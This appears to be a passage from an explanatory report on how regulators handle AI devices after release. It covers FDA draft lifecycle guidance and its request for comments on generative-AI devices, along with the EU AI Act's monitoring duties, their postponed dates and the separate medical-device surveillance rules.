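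The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. The agency aims to finalize it during the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, October 2, 2026). In August 2026, the FDA also requested comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release, but the request sets no rules.

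The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. If a system keeps learning after release, it doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider planned and documented at the first one.

The main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

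The postponed sections include the definition of a high-risk system but not the monitoring requirement, so the requirement presumably has little effect before those dates. A company that sells a tumor detector in the EU still has to monitor it, because the EU's separate medical-device regulation already requires surveillance after sale.
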